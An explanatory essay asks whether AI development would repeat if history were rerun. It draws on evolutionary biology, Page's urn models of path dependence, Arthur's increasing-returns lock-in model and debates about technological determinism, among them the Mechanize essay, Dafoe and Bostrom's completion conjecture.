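# Whether AI development is path-dependent or would repeat if history were rerun

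## What it means to ask whether a history would repeat

The development of artificial intelligence (AI) is path-dependent to the extent that today's systems, and the ways people build and govern them, result from the particular course that events took. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould posed a version of the question about life on Earth that is well known in biology. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he proposed a thought experiment he called replaying life's tape, in which we go back to some early date, erase everything that happened afterwards, let events run again, and see whether the result looks like today's living world.

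Gould started his replay with the great variety of early sea animals preserved in the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in Canada. Most of them left no descendants, and he thought luck largely determined which ones survived. One of the animals was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate (the group that includes all vertebrates). If *Pikaia* had died out too, there might be no fish, mammals or people. Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, drew the opposite lesson. He argued that natural selection repeatedly arrives at the same solutions, and American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017) quotes his view that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited."

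The same experiment works for AI. Suppose history restarted from 1950 or 2012. Would researchers settle on the same methods? Would spending on computing power climb as fast? Would companies publish rules for handling dangerous models? A *rerun* is an imagined repetition of history from a stated date, in which small events may turn out differently. An outcome is *robust* if it appears in most reruns, and *contingent* if small changes in earlier events could have prevented or replaced it. Calling an outcome contingent is a stronger claim than saying it could have been otherwise. Extinct's *Spare thoughts on contingency* explains that the claim points to a series of particular events that had to line up for the outcome to happen.

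### Four choices that specify a rerun

The question of whether a history would repeat has no answer until the person asking specifies four things: when the rerun starts, what may vary in it, how coarsely to describe the outcome, and how long the rerun lasts. For example, in November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that soon had many millions of users. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Whether a rerun would also produce a chatbot used by millions depends on those four choices.

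Whether history would repeat depends on when the rerun starts. A rerun from October 2022 would almost certainly produce ChatGPT, because OpenAI already had the language model it needed. The outcome is less certain from January 2017, before the transformer, the design behind most modern general-purpose AI models, was published. In 1950 the world had only a few electronic computers, so a rerun from then would have to produce the chips, the internet and the text on it before anyone could train a chatbot.

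Microbiologists have measured this effect. In 1988 Richard Lenski set up twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks of broth. The broth contained citrate, which *E. coli* cannot normally use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 30,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it, and the other eleven did not. Lenski's laboratory had frozen living samples about every 500 generations, so his student Zachary Blount could restart that one population from many points in its past. Blount tested more than 40 trillion cells over nearly three years. American Scientist reports that citrate use evolved again 17 times, always in reruns that began from generation 20,000 or later. Some change in the first 20,000 generations had made citrate use easier to evolve, though it remained rare.

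A rerun that starts at a late date keeps much of the actual history. Two people may not disagree, then, if one says the chatbot was inevitable by 2020 and the other says it was a fluke as seen from 1950.

**What may vary.** In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher of biology John Beatty points out that Gould described his experiment in two ways. In one, the replay starts from exactly the same state, and any later differences arise by chance. In the other, someone alters an early event very slightly and watches the consequences grow. Beatty prefers the identical start because, he argues, a replay that simply removes *Pikaia* cannot show whether its survival was a matter of luck, which was what Gould wanted to know. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) read the same book by Gould and conclude that he was thinking more of the altered start.

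If the laws of nature are deterministic, replaying history from an identical start must lead to the same end, and the experiment is trivial. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers raises this objection in Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life* and sees three ways around it. There may be real chance in physics. Each replay may begin with a disturbance too small for any human observer to notice. Or the question may be how plausible the outcome would have seemed to an observer who knew only the state of the world at the start.

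An unnoticeable disturbance is enough for a rerun of AI history. We can ask, without settling whether the universe is deterministic, what would have followed if a grant had gone to another applicant or a promising experiment had crashed. The size of the permitted changes matters far more. A rerun from 2017 that varies only in hiring decisions, lucky experiments and launch dates still contains the same large companies, chips and internet text. If the rerun includes a war that stops chip production for ten years, the chatbot may well fail to appear, but this shows only that large causes have large effects. An outcome is robust if it survives small changes, even if a large one could prevent it.

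Whether a history would repeat depends on how specifically we describe what happened. "A machine that millions of people talk to" is a coarse description. "A chatbot built on a large neural network trained on internet text" is narrower. "A transformer called ChatGPT, released by OpenAI in November 2022" is so narrow that hardly any rerun from a distant date could match it.

The same results can count as repetition or not, depending on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) describes an experiment in which 115 populations of *E. coli*, all from one strain accustomed to 37°C, lived for 2,000 generations at 42.2°C. Every population became better at surviving and reproducing in the heat. When the researchers sequenced one bacterium's descendants from each population, they found more than 1,000 mutations, most of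 which seemed to affect just two systems in the cell. Adaptation to heat therefore recurred in every population, but the specific mutations recurred much less. Blount and colleagues find that, across many such experiments, populations that match in overall fitness differ more in their traits and still more in their genes.

Someone can easily win an argument about inevitability by switching partway through to a broader or narrower description of the outcome. A person who says that AI history would repeat should specify the level of description before looking at the evidence.

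Whether a history repeats can depend on how long the rerun lasts. A rerun from 2017 that had no popular chatbot by the end of 2022 might have one by 2026. That would count as a repetition if the outcome were described as "a popular chatbot appears", but not if it were described as "a popular chatbot appears by the end of 2022". Longer reruns tend to look more alike because delayed developments have more time to occur.

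In other processes, differences grow with time. At generation 30,000, none of Lenski's twelve populations could live on citrate, and an observer who stopped there would have called them uniform in this respect. By generation 31,500, one of them could, and it was still the only one after more than 65,000 generations. Orgogozo warns more generally that populations that converge on a nearby optimum over a short period may not reach the best available one over a longer period.

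### Path dependence and its near relations

A process is path-dependent, in the broad sense, if its later results depend on its earlier course. In *Path Dependence* (2006), the political scientist Scott Page complained that the term had become a fashionable way of saying that history matters, and that this loose use no longer helped anyone analyse anything. Almost everything people do depends on the past in some way, so Page wanted to know in what way and for how long.

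His framework is simple. Time runs in steps. Write *x*<sub>t+1</sub> for the next outcome and *h*<sub>t</sub> for the history so far. A rule *G*<sub>t</sub> leads from one to the other:

*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *G*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>t</sub>)

The rule may be random, in which case the history determines only the probability of each possible next outcome. In Page's definitions, a process has *outcome dependence* if the outcome in a period depends on past outcomes (or on which period it is). It has *equilibrium dependence* if past outcomes affect the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is how often each one occurs once the process has run for a very long time. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse.

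Page uses the settlement of the American West to show how each year's result can depend on the past even when the eventual result does not. Whether farmers, ranchers, trappers or gold-seekers went first would have affected which regions filled up in which years. But if expansion across the continent was bound to happen, as many Americans of the 1840s believed, people would have moved from Ohio to California sooner or later, with or without that decade's gold strike.

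Hardly anyone would dispute that chatbots show the weaker property, outcome dependence. OpenAI rather than Google had the most popular chatbot in 2023 because of decisions that people at both companies had made in earlier years. The contested claim is equilibrium dependence, that different early events would have led to a different kind of AI decades later. Evidence for the weaker claim does not establish the stronger one, and Page thinks scholars often conflate the two. Jackson and Kollman (2012), in *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence*, distinguish them by which part of the past matters. They call a process path dependent, or equilibrium dependent, if early conditions continue to matter, and outcome dependent if recent history does.

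A chaotic system is fully deterministic, but a tiny difference at the start grows until two histories have little in common. Page's processes, by contrast, usually involve chance. Early random events shift the odds of what comes later, and further chance events can shift them back. A chaotic system can also have a long-run pattern that early events do not affect, even though its details are unpredictable. Weather is chaotic, and a small disturbance can ruin a forecast for a day two months ahead, yet July in London stays warmer than January.

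### Two urns

Page shows the difference between his two properties with two urns that each start with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds one more ball.

In the *Polya urn*, the added ball has the same colour as the one drawn, so drawing red makes red more likely on the next draw. Economists, notably Brian Arthur, have used this kind of reinforcement to model how buyers choose between rival technologies.

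After any number of draws, every possible count of reds is equally likely. The chance of drawing three reds and then a blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is 1/20. The chance of a blue and then three reds is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, also 1/20. Three reds and one blue can come up in four orders, each with the same probability, so the chance of exactly three reds in four draws is 4/20, or one in five. The other possible counts, zero, one, two and four, each have the same chance. In general, any given order of *k* reds in *n* draws has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders. The product is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. As the draws go on, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to one.

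The early draws largely determine the long-run share of each colour. If the first three draws are red, the urn holds four red balls and one blue, and the odds are 15 to 1 that red will hold the majority in the long run. If the urn already holds fifty of each colour, three reds in a row raise the red share only to 53 out of 103. Later draws depend on how many balls of each colour the urn holds, not on the order in which they were drawn. Page's strictest sense of path dependence requires that order matter, so he excludes the Polya urn and jokingly calls it "phat-dependent" (an anagram of "path"). It is still path-dependent in the broad sense used here, and it has equilibrium dependence by Page's own definition.

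In the *balancing urn*, the added ball is the opposite colour to the one drawn. After a first red draw the urn holds one red ball and two blue, so the chance of a second red falls to 1/3. After two reds it falls to 1/4. Each draw depends on the past, as in the Polya urn. But if a large balancing urn is 60% red, red draws are more common than blue ones and each adds a blue ball, so the red share falls. The red share moves towards one half from any starting mixture.

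Four draws are enough for the two rules to give very different odds:

| Reds in four draws | Polya urn | Balancing urn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 55% |
| 3 | 20% | 21.7% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.8% |

The balancing urn has outcome dependence without equilibrium dependence. The Polya urn has both, but a single urn that settles near one half could have followed either rule. Research fields could resemble either urn. If students, money and equipment all go to the method with the latest success, the field behaves like a Polya urn. If crowding into one method leaves easy discoveries in the neglected ones, and researchers pursue them, the field behaves more like a balancing urn.

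However, reinforcement does not always make the long-run outcome depend on early events. A technology has *increasing returns* when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, and a century ago petrol, steam and electric cars all had them. Electric cars outsold petrol cars at first, but Page thinks petrol would still win nearly every rerun because its returns were much larger. Drivers could carry petrol in a can, while electricity was available only in cities and most Americans lived in the country. In urn terms, both colours reinforce themselves, but one does so much more strongly that it takes over regardless of the early draws.

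Page uses a theorem about random processes to set a high bar for claims that history matters in the long run. Suppose a process has a fixed, finite number of possible states, the odds of moving between them never change, and some route, however unlikely, leads from any state to any other. Then its long-run distribution is the same whatever happened early on. Anyone who claims equilibrium dependence must therefore show that at least one of these conditions fails. The obvious candidates for AI are that companies and laws change the odds as they go, that the number of possible states is enormous, and that some decisions may close off others for good. But a failed condition is not enough to prove equilibrium dependence. The balancing urn has no finite set of states because it keeps growing, yet it still ends near one half.

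### The parts of AI history in question

A *neural network* is a computer program made of many simple connected units in layers, with numbers, called weights, that set the strength of each connection. The computer sets these weights during *training* by working through a very large number of examples and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs improve. A network that learns from text, for instance, may have to predict the next word. *Training computation* is the total amount of calculation that training takes. Current general-purpose AI systems all rely on neural networks, and one question is whether researchers would have arrived at them again if history were rerun.

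A *scaling law* is the measured relation between a model's prediction error and its size, training data and training computation. It allows a developer to estimate how much the error will fall if the next training run uses, say, ten times the computation, but not when that run will happen. A *scaling trend* is growth over calendar time in computation, spending or measured capability. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, whereas a year earlier the limit was under ten minutes. A scaling law could hold in every rerun while the trend differed widely between them, because the trend depends on whether and when people decide to pay for larger training runs.

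A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach. For example, a company might promise to add specified protections before release if tests suggest that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most such risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. How likely these frameworks are to recur in a rerun also depends on how specifically we describe them. A rerun is much more likely to produce one developer that eventually writes down precautions for a dangerous product than a dozen that publish policies built around capability thresholds within a few years of the first popular chatbots.

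## The view that AI development follows a fixed order

Some people believe that a rerun of history would produce much the same technology whatever anyone decided. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong form of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs with AI. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least "to a first approximation", and that much the same technologies will appear "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way" whatever people choose now. They compare humanity to a stream that people can slow with barriers but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor.

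This goes further than calling an outcome robust, because Barnett and colleagues expect the most useful technologies to survive even deliberate attempts to ban them. They focus mainly on AI agents that could do a whole job without human help, which they think someone will build even if many people would prefer AI that only assists workers. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound.

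### Why inventions might arrive in order

The argument starts from the fact that discoveries depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before people knew how to generate it. Barnett and colleagues call this structure of dependencies a tech tree, and they think people discover it rather than design it.

Few people would dispute that some inventions depend on earlier ones, but these dependencies alone leave much of the order open. Six inventions can come in 720 different orders. If they form two separate lines of three, and each invention needs the one before it in its line, 20 orders remain possible, because nothing determines how the two lines interleave. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the political scientist Allan Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt. He points out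 that nobody needed a car engine to invent it, so people could have had seatbelts ready before the first cars, but drivers waited decades for them.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that inventions usually appear soon after they become possible. If so, technologies appear in roughly the order in which they become possible. The evidence they give is that people working separately often invent the same thing at almost the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to produce the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone.

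Barnett and colleagues use GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, as their AI example. They infer from the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, that the computation needed for a model at that level became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

The two-year delay before GPT-4 is short, but it is a single case, and one in which the product did arrive. To show that inventions usually arrive soon after they become possible, someone would need a list of things that had become possible, including those, like the seatbelt, that nobody made for a long time. Nvidia's revenue also reflects its customers' decisions to buy chips, so the computation was available by 2020 partly because of those decisions. GPT-4 is good evidence that someone will use a large supply of computation soon after it exists, but much weaker evidence that the supply would appear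 at the same time in a rerun.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that isolated societies converge on the same technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached the New World in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet both the Aztecs and the Spanish irrigated their fields, laid out cities on grids around central plazas, used the number zero, wore dyed cotton and paid taxes to bureaucracies under a monarch. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid), which evolved independently and both work like a camera.

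How much this proves depends on how detailed the comparison is. The Aztecs had none of the steel, guns or ocean-going ships that the Spanish had. Vertebrate and octopus eyes are also wired differently. In vertebrates, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave a blind spot, while in octopuses they run behind it. Barnett and colleagues themselves note that people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica.

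Hall and Héroult arrived at the same very specific method, but they worked from the same nineteenth-century chemistry, so their case resembles a rerun that starts only a few years before the result. The case of the Aztecs and the Spanish is closer to a rerun that starts more than 10,000 years before, but what they had in common was far less specific. Neither comparison shows that a particular design would reappear after a long separate history, so it is a stretch to infer from them that a rerun from 1950 would arrive at anything as specific as a transformer.

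### Technologies that people have declined

Even if inventions become possible in a fixed order, people might refuse some of them. Barnett and colleagues reply that refusal lasts only when people give up little by refusing. Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries censored the printing press and still failed to contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with a built-in way for the government to read messages, but the effort collapsed within five years.

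In all three cases the technology already existed and people were trying to stop it spreading. Designs and software are easy to copy, which makes their spread especially hard to stop. The cases are weaker evidence about whether people could hold back a technology that nobody has built yet, particularly if building it takes large, conspicuous facilities.

Nuclear power seems to be a technology that countries successfully refused. Barnett and colleagues argue that countries could do without it because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power did the same job for nearly the same price. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, complicates this explanation with a history of nuclear costs. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction, as usually happens with a new technology. From around 1970, regulation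 and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Coal and gas may therefore have remained good substitutes partly because opponents had stopped nuclear power from getting cheaper.

Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the better test, since no conventional weapon comes close to them and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. This is good evidence that some state will build a weapon that has no equal, but not that every capable state will. Nine states have nuclear weapons, while rich industrial countries such as Japan and Germany have not built them. An alliance with a nuclear power may be a substitute for having a bomb, but counting it as one shows how broadly "substitute" can be defined.

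Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample" to their view. They give it little weight because cloning would take decades or even centuries to provide a competitive advantage, and it became feasible only about a generation ago.

With these exceptions, the claim is that people will not permanently forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no good substitute. Evidence could refute this only if someone stated in advance how large the advantage must be, how soon it must arrive, and how many years of abstention count as forgoing the technology rather than delaying it. Barnett and colleagues do not set these limits. Because they accept that people can delay a technology, they can describe anything that remains unbuilt as delayed. The claim also becomes true by definition if the only reason to call a technology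 replaceable is that people managed without it.

A fair test would look for cases in which someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others. AI Impacts collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. One is geoengineering, which would use aircraft or other means to spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere and cool the planet. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year. The global benefits would be roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, and large countries could each gain at least tens of billions a year. No large country has done it, and opposition from most climate scientists has held back even the research that might show whether the risks are small.

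Most of those benefits lie in the future, however, so Barnett and colleagues could object that the advantage would not come quickly. This objection doesn't apply to human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner, yet nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had already approved several. But it is unclear whether the vaccine makers could have profited from that month, and AI Impacts regards this uncertainty about who stood to gain as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists human genetic engineering and the use of nuclear explosions in construction, though the group has not investigated either.

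None of these cases clearly refutes the restricted claim, but they show that a large benefit to society is not enough to get a technology built. Someone must also expect to capture that benefit. AI probably meets this condition better than geoengineering or nuclear power, because companies can sell access to a model, so the claim that people will not forgo a technology is more plausible for AI than for technology in general.

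### Competition as the selecting mechanism

Dafoe makes a weaker claim than Barnett and colleagues and explains more fully why refusal tends to fail. Before becoming director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, he wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, broadly the idea that technology shapes society and develops by its own logic. He distinguishes several ideas that people group under the term.

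One idea Dafoe includes is technological politics, in which people build their political aims into objects. The planners of Paris, for instance, laid out straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach riots more easily. Another is technological momentum, in which a system becomes hard to leave once people have built around it, as American cities have been built around the car. Dafoe also includes unintended consequences, where inventions change a society in ways nobody intended. None of these implies a fixed order of development. Momentum suggests path dependence instead, because an early choice can constrain later ones.

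The idea closest to a fixed order concerns long-run trends, such as the steady increase in the speed of transport. Dafoe attributes these trends to military and economic competition. An old argument against determinism holds that a new technology "merely opens the door", and Dafoe adds that competition "forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, its rivals must adopt it or lose resources to that group. Defeats can be rare because people anticipate them, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one aircraft after another. Bertram had proposed a similar mechanism in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, in which a higher level of technology raises a state's chance of surviving conflict.

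Dafoe's main case is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until the craft was forgotten. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannons and promised to return with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

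The case also shows that the mechanism is weak when a state is difficult to invade. Japan could refuse guns for two centuries because it was an island, while a state on the Asian steppe would have had much less time. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in the modern era, but he thinks fear of falling behind a rival still drives reform. He also thinks that what historians find depends on the scale they study. Those who look closely at individual decisions tend to find choice and accident, while those who look at centuries tend to find patterns, and both can be right at their own scale.

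Other research partly supports this mechanism. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology to avoid attack or coercion. But competition does not produce the same result everywhere. Gunpowder originated in China and armies used it expertly across Eurasia, yet by the 1700s Europeans dominated the technology. According to the article *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, explaining why they took it further than anyone else requires differences in political incentives and military conditions as well as competition. If these differences helped to bring about colonialism and the slave trade, as the article suggests, competition alone did not determine some very important outcomes.

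80,000 Hours records Dafoe's view that each AI breakthrough has a window of time. Researchers understood gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network's weights, long before computation was cheap enough for it to be very useful. If they had missed the idea, he argues, cheap computation would soon have let any doctoral student try it. The breakthrough therefore could not have had its effect much earlier and probably would not have come much later. This argument concerns roughly when a method appears once computation reaches a certain price, and does not explain why the price fell when it did.

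### The technological completion conjecture

A still weaker claim drops the fixed order. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009), a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compared research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines where the piles build up first, but the sand eventually fills the whole box if you keep pouring.

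His claim concerns capabilities, such as being able to cure a disease, rather than the technologies that provide them, so if one technology fails, another can provide the same capability. He also limits it to important basic capabilities. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* restates the claim without this limit, so that it covers every technological capability the laws of physics allow, which is much harder to believe.

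Bostrom says that if human history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a different time or place, or there might be only a slow trickle of invention instead. He compares long-run prediction to predicting a journey. It may be hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five.

The conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while other research continues. Because the conjecture sets no deadline, however, no one could establish either from a finite stretch of history. It is also a poor guide to whether a rerun from 2012 would produce capable AI by 2026, since it is consistent with chatbots arriving in 2022, 2080 or 2400.

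### Arrival, form and abstention

People often start from the claim that a technology will arrive, then infer that it will take a particular form, and then that it makes no difference if one company or country declines to build it. Each claim needs its own argument.

The best-supported claim is that people will eventually obtain a very useful capability. Barnett and colleagues, Dafoe and Bostrom all give reasons to expect this, although they differ on how soon. The case is especially strong for AI because so many organisations can profit from it.

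Barnett and colleagues rely more on economics than on history when they argue about the form AI will take. They point out that someone with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a company that has built one cleaning robot can build a thousand and clean a thousand rooms with no workers. They conclude that machines that replace workers will outcompete tools that assist them. This is a reason to expect automation in the long run, if the machines become good and cheap enough. We cannot infer from it whether those machines would run on neural networks, who would control them or how much autonomy they would have. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all.

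The claim about abstention is the weakest. Barnett and colleagues say that we can choose whether to hasten automation or wait for others to begin it, so they accept that one actor can affect the date. The size of that effect depends on how many others are trying. Suppose several groups work independently, each with the same constant chance per year of making a breakthrough, and one group alone would take ten years on average. Two groups would take five years on average, so losing one would double the expected wait. Ten groups would take one year on average, and losing one would add only about six weeks.

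These calculations assume that the groups do not influence one another. If the group that drops out would have published ideas the others needed, the delay is longer. Dafoe guesses that without any investment in AI safety research, methods for making models follow people's intentions might have arrived about two years later, once customers demanded them. Even a short delay can change who gets there first. If Bell had been slower, the world would still have had the telephone, but someone else might have held the patent. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, points out that the route a society takes to an expected outcome can matter a great deal to the people who live through it.

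One person can also change what others are willing to do. For years climate scientists treated geoengineering as a forbidden subject, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

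## The view that early events and choices set the path

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how chance events could change which technology people end up with. He modelled a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. Chance events early on can give one technology a lead that its rival never makes up. The result is *lock-in*, a state in which switching to an alternative has become too costly, even if the alternative is as good or better. Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, think accidents and decisions can delay a technology but rarely change which one people end up with.

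### Why adoption makes a technology more attractive

Arthur published a first version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), which gives several reasons for increasing returns. One is learning. Engineers see what goes wrong with a technology in use and fix it in the next version, as they did with supersonic aircraft once the first designs had flown. Another is infrastructure. People buy machinery and learn skills that suit the technology they already have, so a rival that needs different ones struggles to get started. Arthur thought this had happened with FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s.

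Compatibility also matters. A railway gains more from a track gauge that neighbouring railways use, and a typist gains more from learning the QWERTY keyboard if most offices have one. People choosing between standards therefore try to guess what others will choose, and even a guess based on little evidence can come true if enough people act on it.

All of these could apply to AI methods. Researchers get better at training the kind of network they already use, companies write software for it, and students learn it because they expect employers to want it.

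Some technologies have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because good dam sites run out. People then turn to whichever technology is less used, much as in the balancing urn, and the two technologies share the market.

### The model in numbers

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People choose between them one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out. Each person picks the technology that is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

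Suppose half of the arrivals value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each past adoption adds 0.1 to the value of that technology. The first arrivals simply follow their own preferences. But once A is 21 adopters ahead, its extra adoptions are worth 2.1 to everyone, which outweighs a preference of 2 for B. From then on every arrival chooses A. (At a lead of exactly 20 the two are tied for some people, and we can assume they stick with their own preference.)

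The lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, as if by coin toss, until it reaches 21 on one side or the other, which takes 441 arrivals on average. Each technology wins in half of the reruns, and someone who knows only the preferences and the returns can't predict which will win a given one.

If 60% of arrivals prefer A, B wins in only about 0.02% of reruns. Every order of arrivals that ends with B 21 ahead has a mirror image, with each person's preference swapped, that ends with A 21 ahead. The mirror image has 21 more people who prefer A and 21 fewer who prefer B, so it is (60/40)<sup>21</sup> times as likely, or about 5,000 times. A is therefore about 5,000 times as likely to win as B.

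In general, if a share *p* of arrivals prefers A and a lead of *N* locks in either technology, then

probability that B wins = 1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*N*</sup>)

This is a special case of the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, which also covers markets where one technology needs a bigger lead than the other.

If each adoption adds 1 instead of 0.1, a lead of 3 is enough to outweigh anyone's preference. With 60% of arrivals still favouring A, B now wins in about 23% of reruns. The table gives B's chances for other shares.

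| Arrivals who prefer A | B wins if each adoption adds 0.1 | B wins if each adoption adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 30% | 47% |
| 55% | 1.5% | 35% |
| 60% | 0.02% | 23% |

Every market in the table has increasing returns and ends with one technology taking all new adopters, but the winner is nearly certain in some markets and as unpredictable as a coin toss in others. Increasing returns alone therefore do not make the winner unpredictable. It is unpredictable when the technologies start out almost equally popular, or when the returns are so strong that a few early adopters can determine the outcome. If AI methods improve with use, that is a reason to expect one method to take over, but it does not show that a different one could easily have done so.

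Lock-in to a worse technology need not involve luck. Suppose everyone values A at 10 and B at 8 at the start, but each adoption of A adds 0.1 to its value and each adoption of B adds 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, so everyone chooses A in every rerun. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 38 if people had adopted it instead.

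It is also hard to tell afterwards whether the winning technology was the better one. Arthur gives the example of petrol cars, which gained a small lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Manufacturers then put their effort into petrol. He cites engineering studies suggesting that steam might have been preferable with the same development. If a technology improves because people use it, its present quality is partly a result of having won. The same caution applies to comparisons of today's neural networks with methods that few people have worked on for decades.

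In the model, rival technologies can coexist. If the gains from adoption run out before either technology has a decisive lead, later adopters may go back to following their own preferences. An early advantage in AI could fade in this way if additional users no longer improved any of the rival methods much.

### Rare decisive events

In a reply to the Mechanize essay, Ilija Lichkovski argues that a few people and moments have had far more influence on history than all the rest. His main example is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Lichkovski also cites Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet officer who opposed launching a nuclear torpedo from his submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A different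 decision by either man might have led to nuclear war.

These near-misses are good evidence that a small event could have prevented AI, since a war that destroyed industrial civilisation in 1983 would have ruled out the release of a chatbot in 2022. But they are almost no evidence of the order in which a surviving civilisation makes its inventions. If, for illustration, a tenth of reruns from 1960 ended in a war that stopped all research, capable AI could appear in at most 90% of reruns, but all of those could still reach it by the same methods in the same order. Bostrom's completion conjecture already makes an exception for cases where research stops.

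A smaller war might have changed the order of invention, for example by destroying chip factories or driving researchers to another country. Lichkovski would need to argue for a case like that to use Petrov as an example against a fixed order.

Lichkovski's other examples are more relevant. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed type for thousands of characters, far more than European printers did. He also argues that the spread of Catholicism helped cause the Scientific Revolution by breaking up kinship networks, which made way for institutions such as universities. If he is right, where and when a technology takes off depends heavily on the society around it. But a writing system and a religion are large, long-lasting causes, so neither example shows that history depends on small events.

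Lichkovski also thinks that small differences, multiplied across many societies and technologies, make histories diverge. But this happens only if something amplifies the early differences. If Arthur's model had no increasing returns and preferences were evenly split, everyone would just follow their own preference. The typical gap between A and B would be about 10 adopters after 100 arrivals and about 100 after 10,000. As a share of all adopters, the gap would shrink from 10% to 1%, leaving each technology with very nearly half the market. Accidents can therefore accumulate for a long time while the broad result becomes more predictable.

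A colleague of Lichkovski's published a reply defending convergence. The colleague argues that people have to produce things to live, that each technology meets some need, and that over time people replace it with whatever meets the need better. The colleague therefore sees the second appearance of movable type as a sign that people were bound to want it. Accidents affect how long societies follow different routes. For instance, Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but nobody used one in combat for almost two centuries because there was not yet a way to propel it and keep its crew alive. Clay tablets and calligraphy eventually gave way to print and then to digital text, which can easily include Chinese characters.

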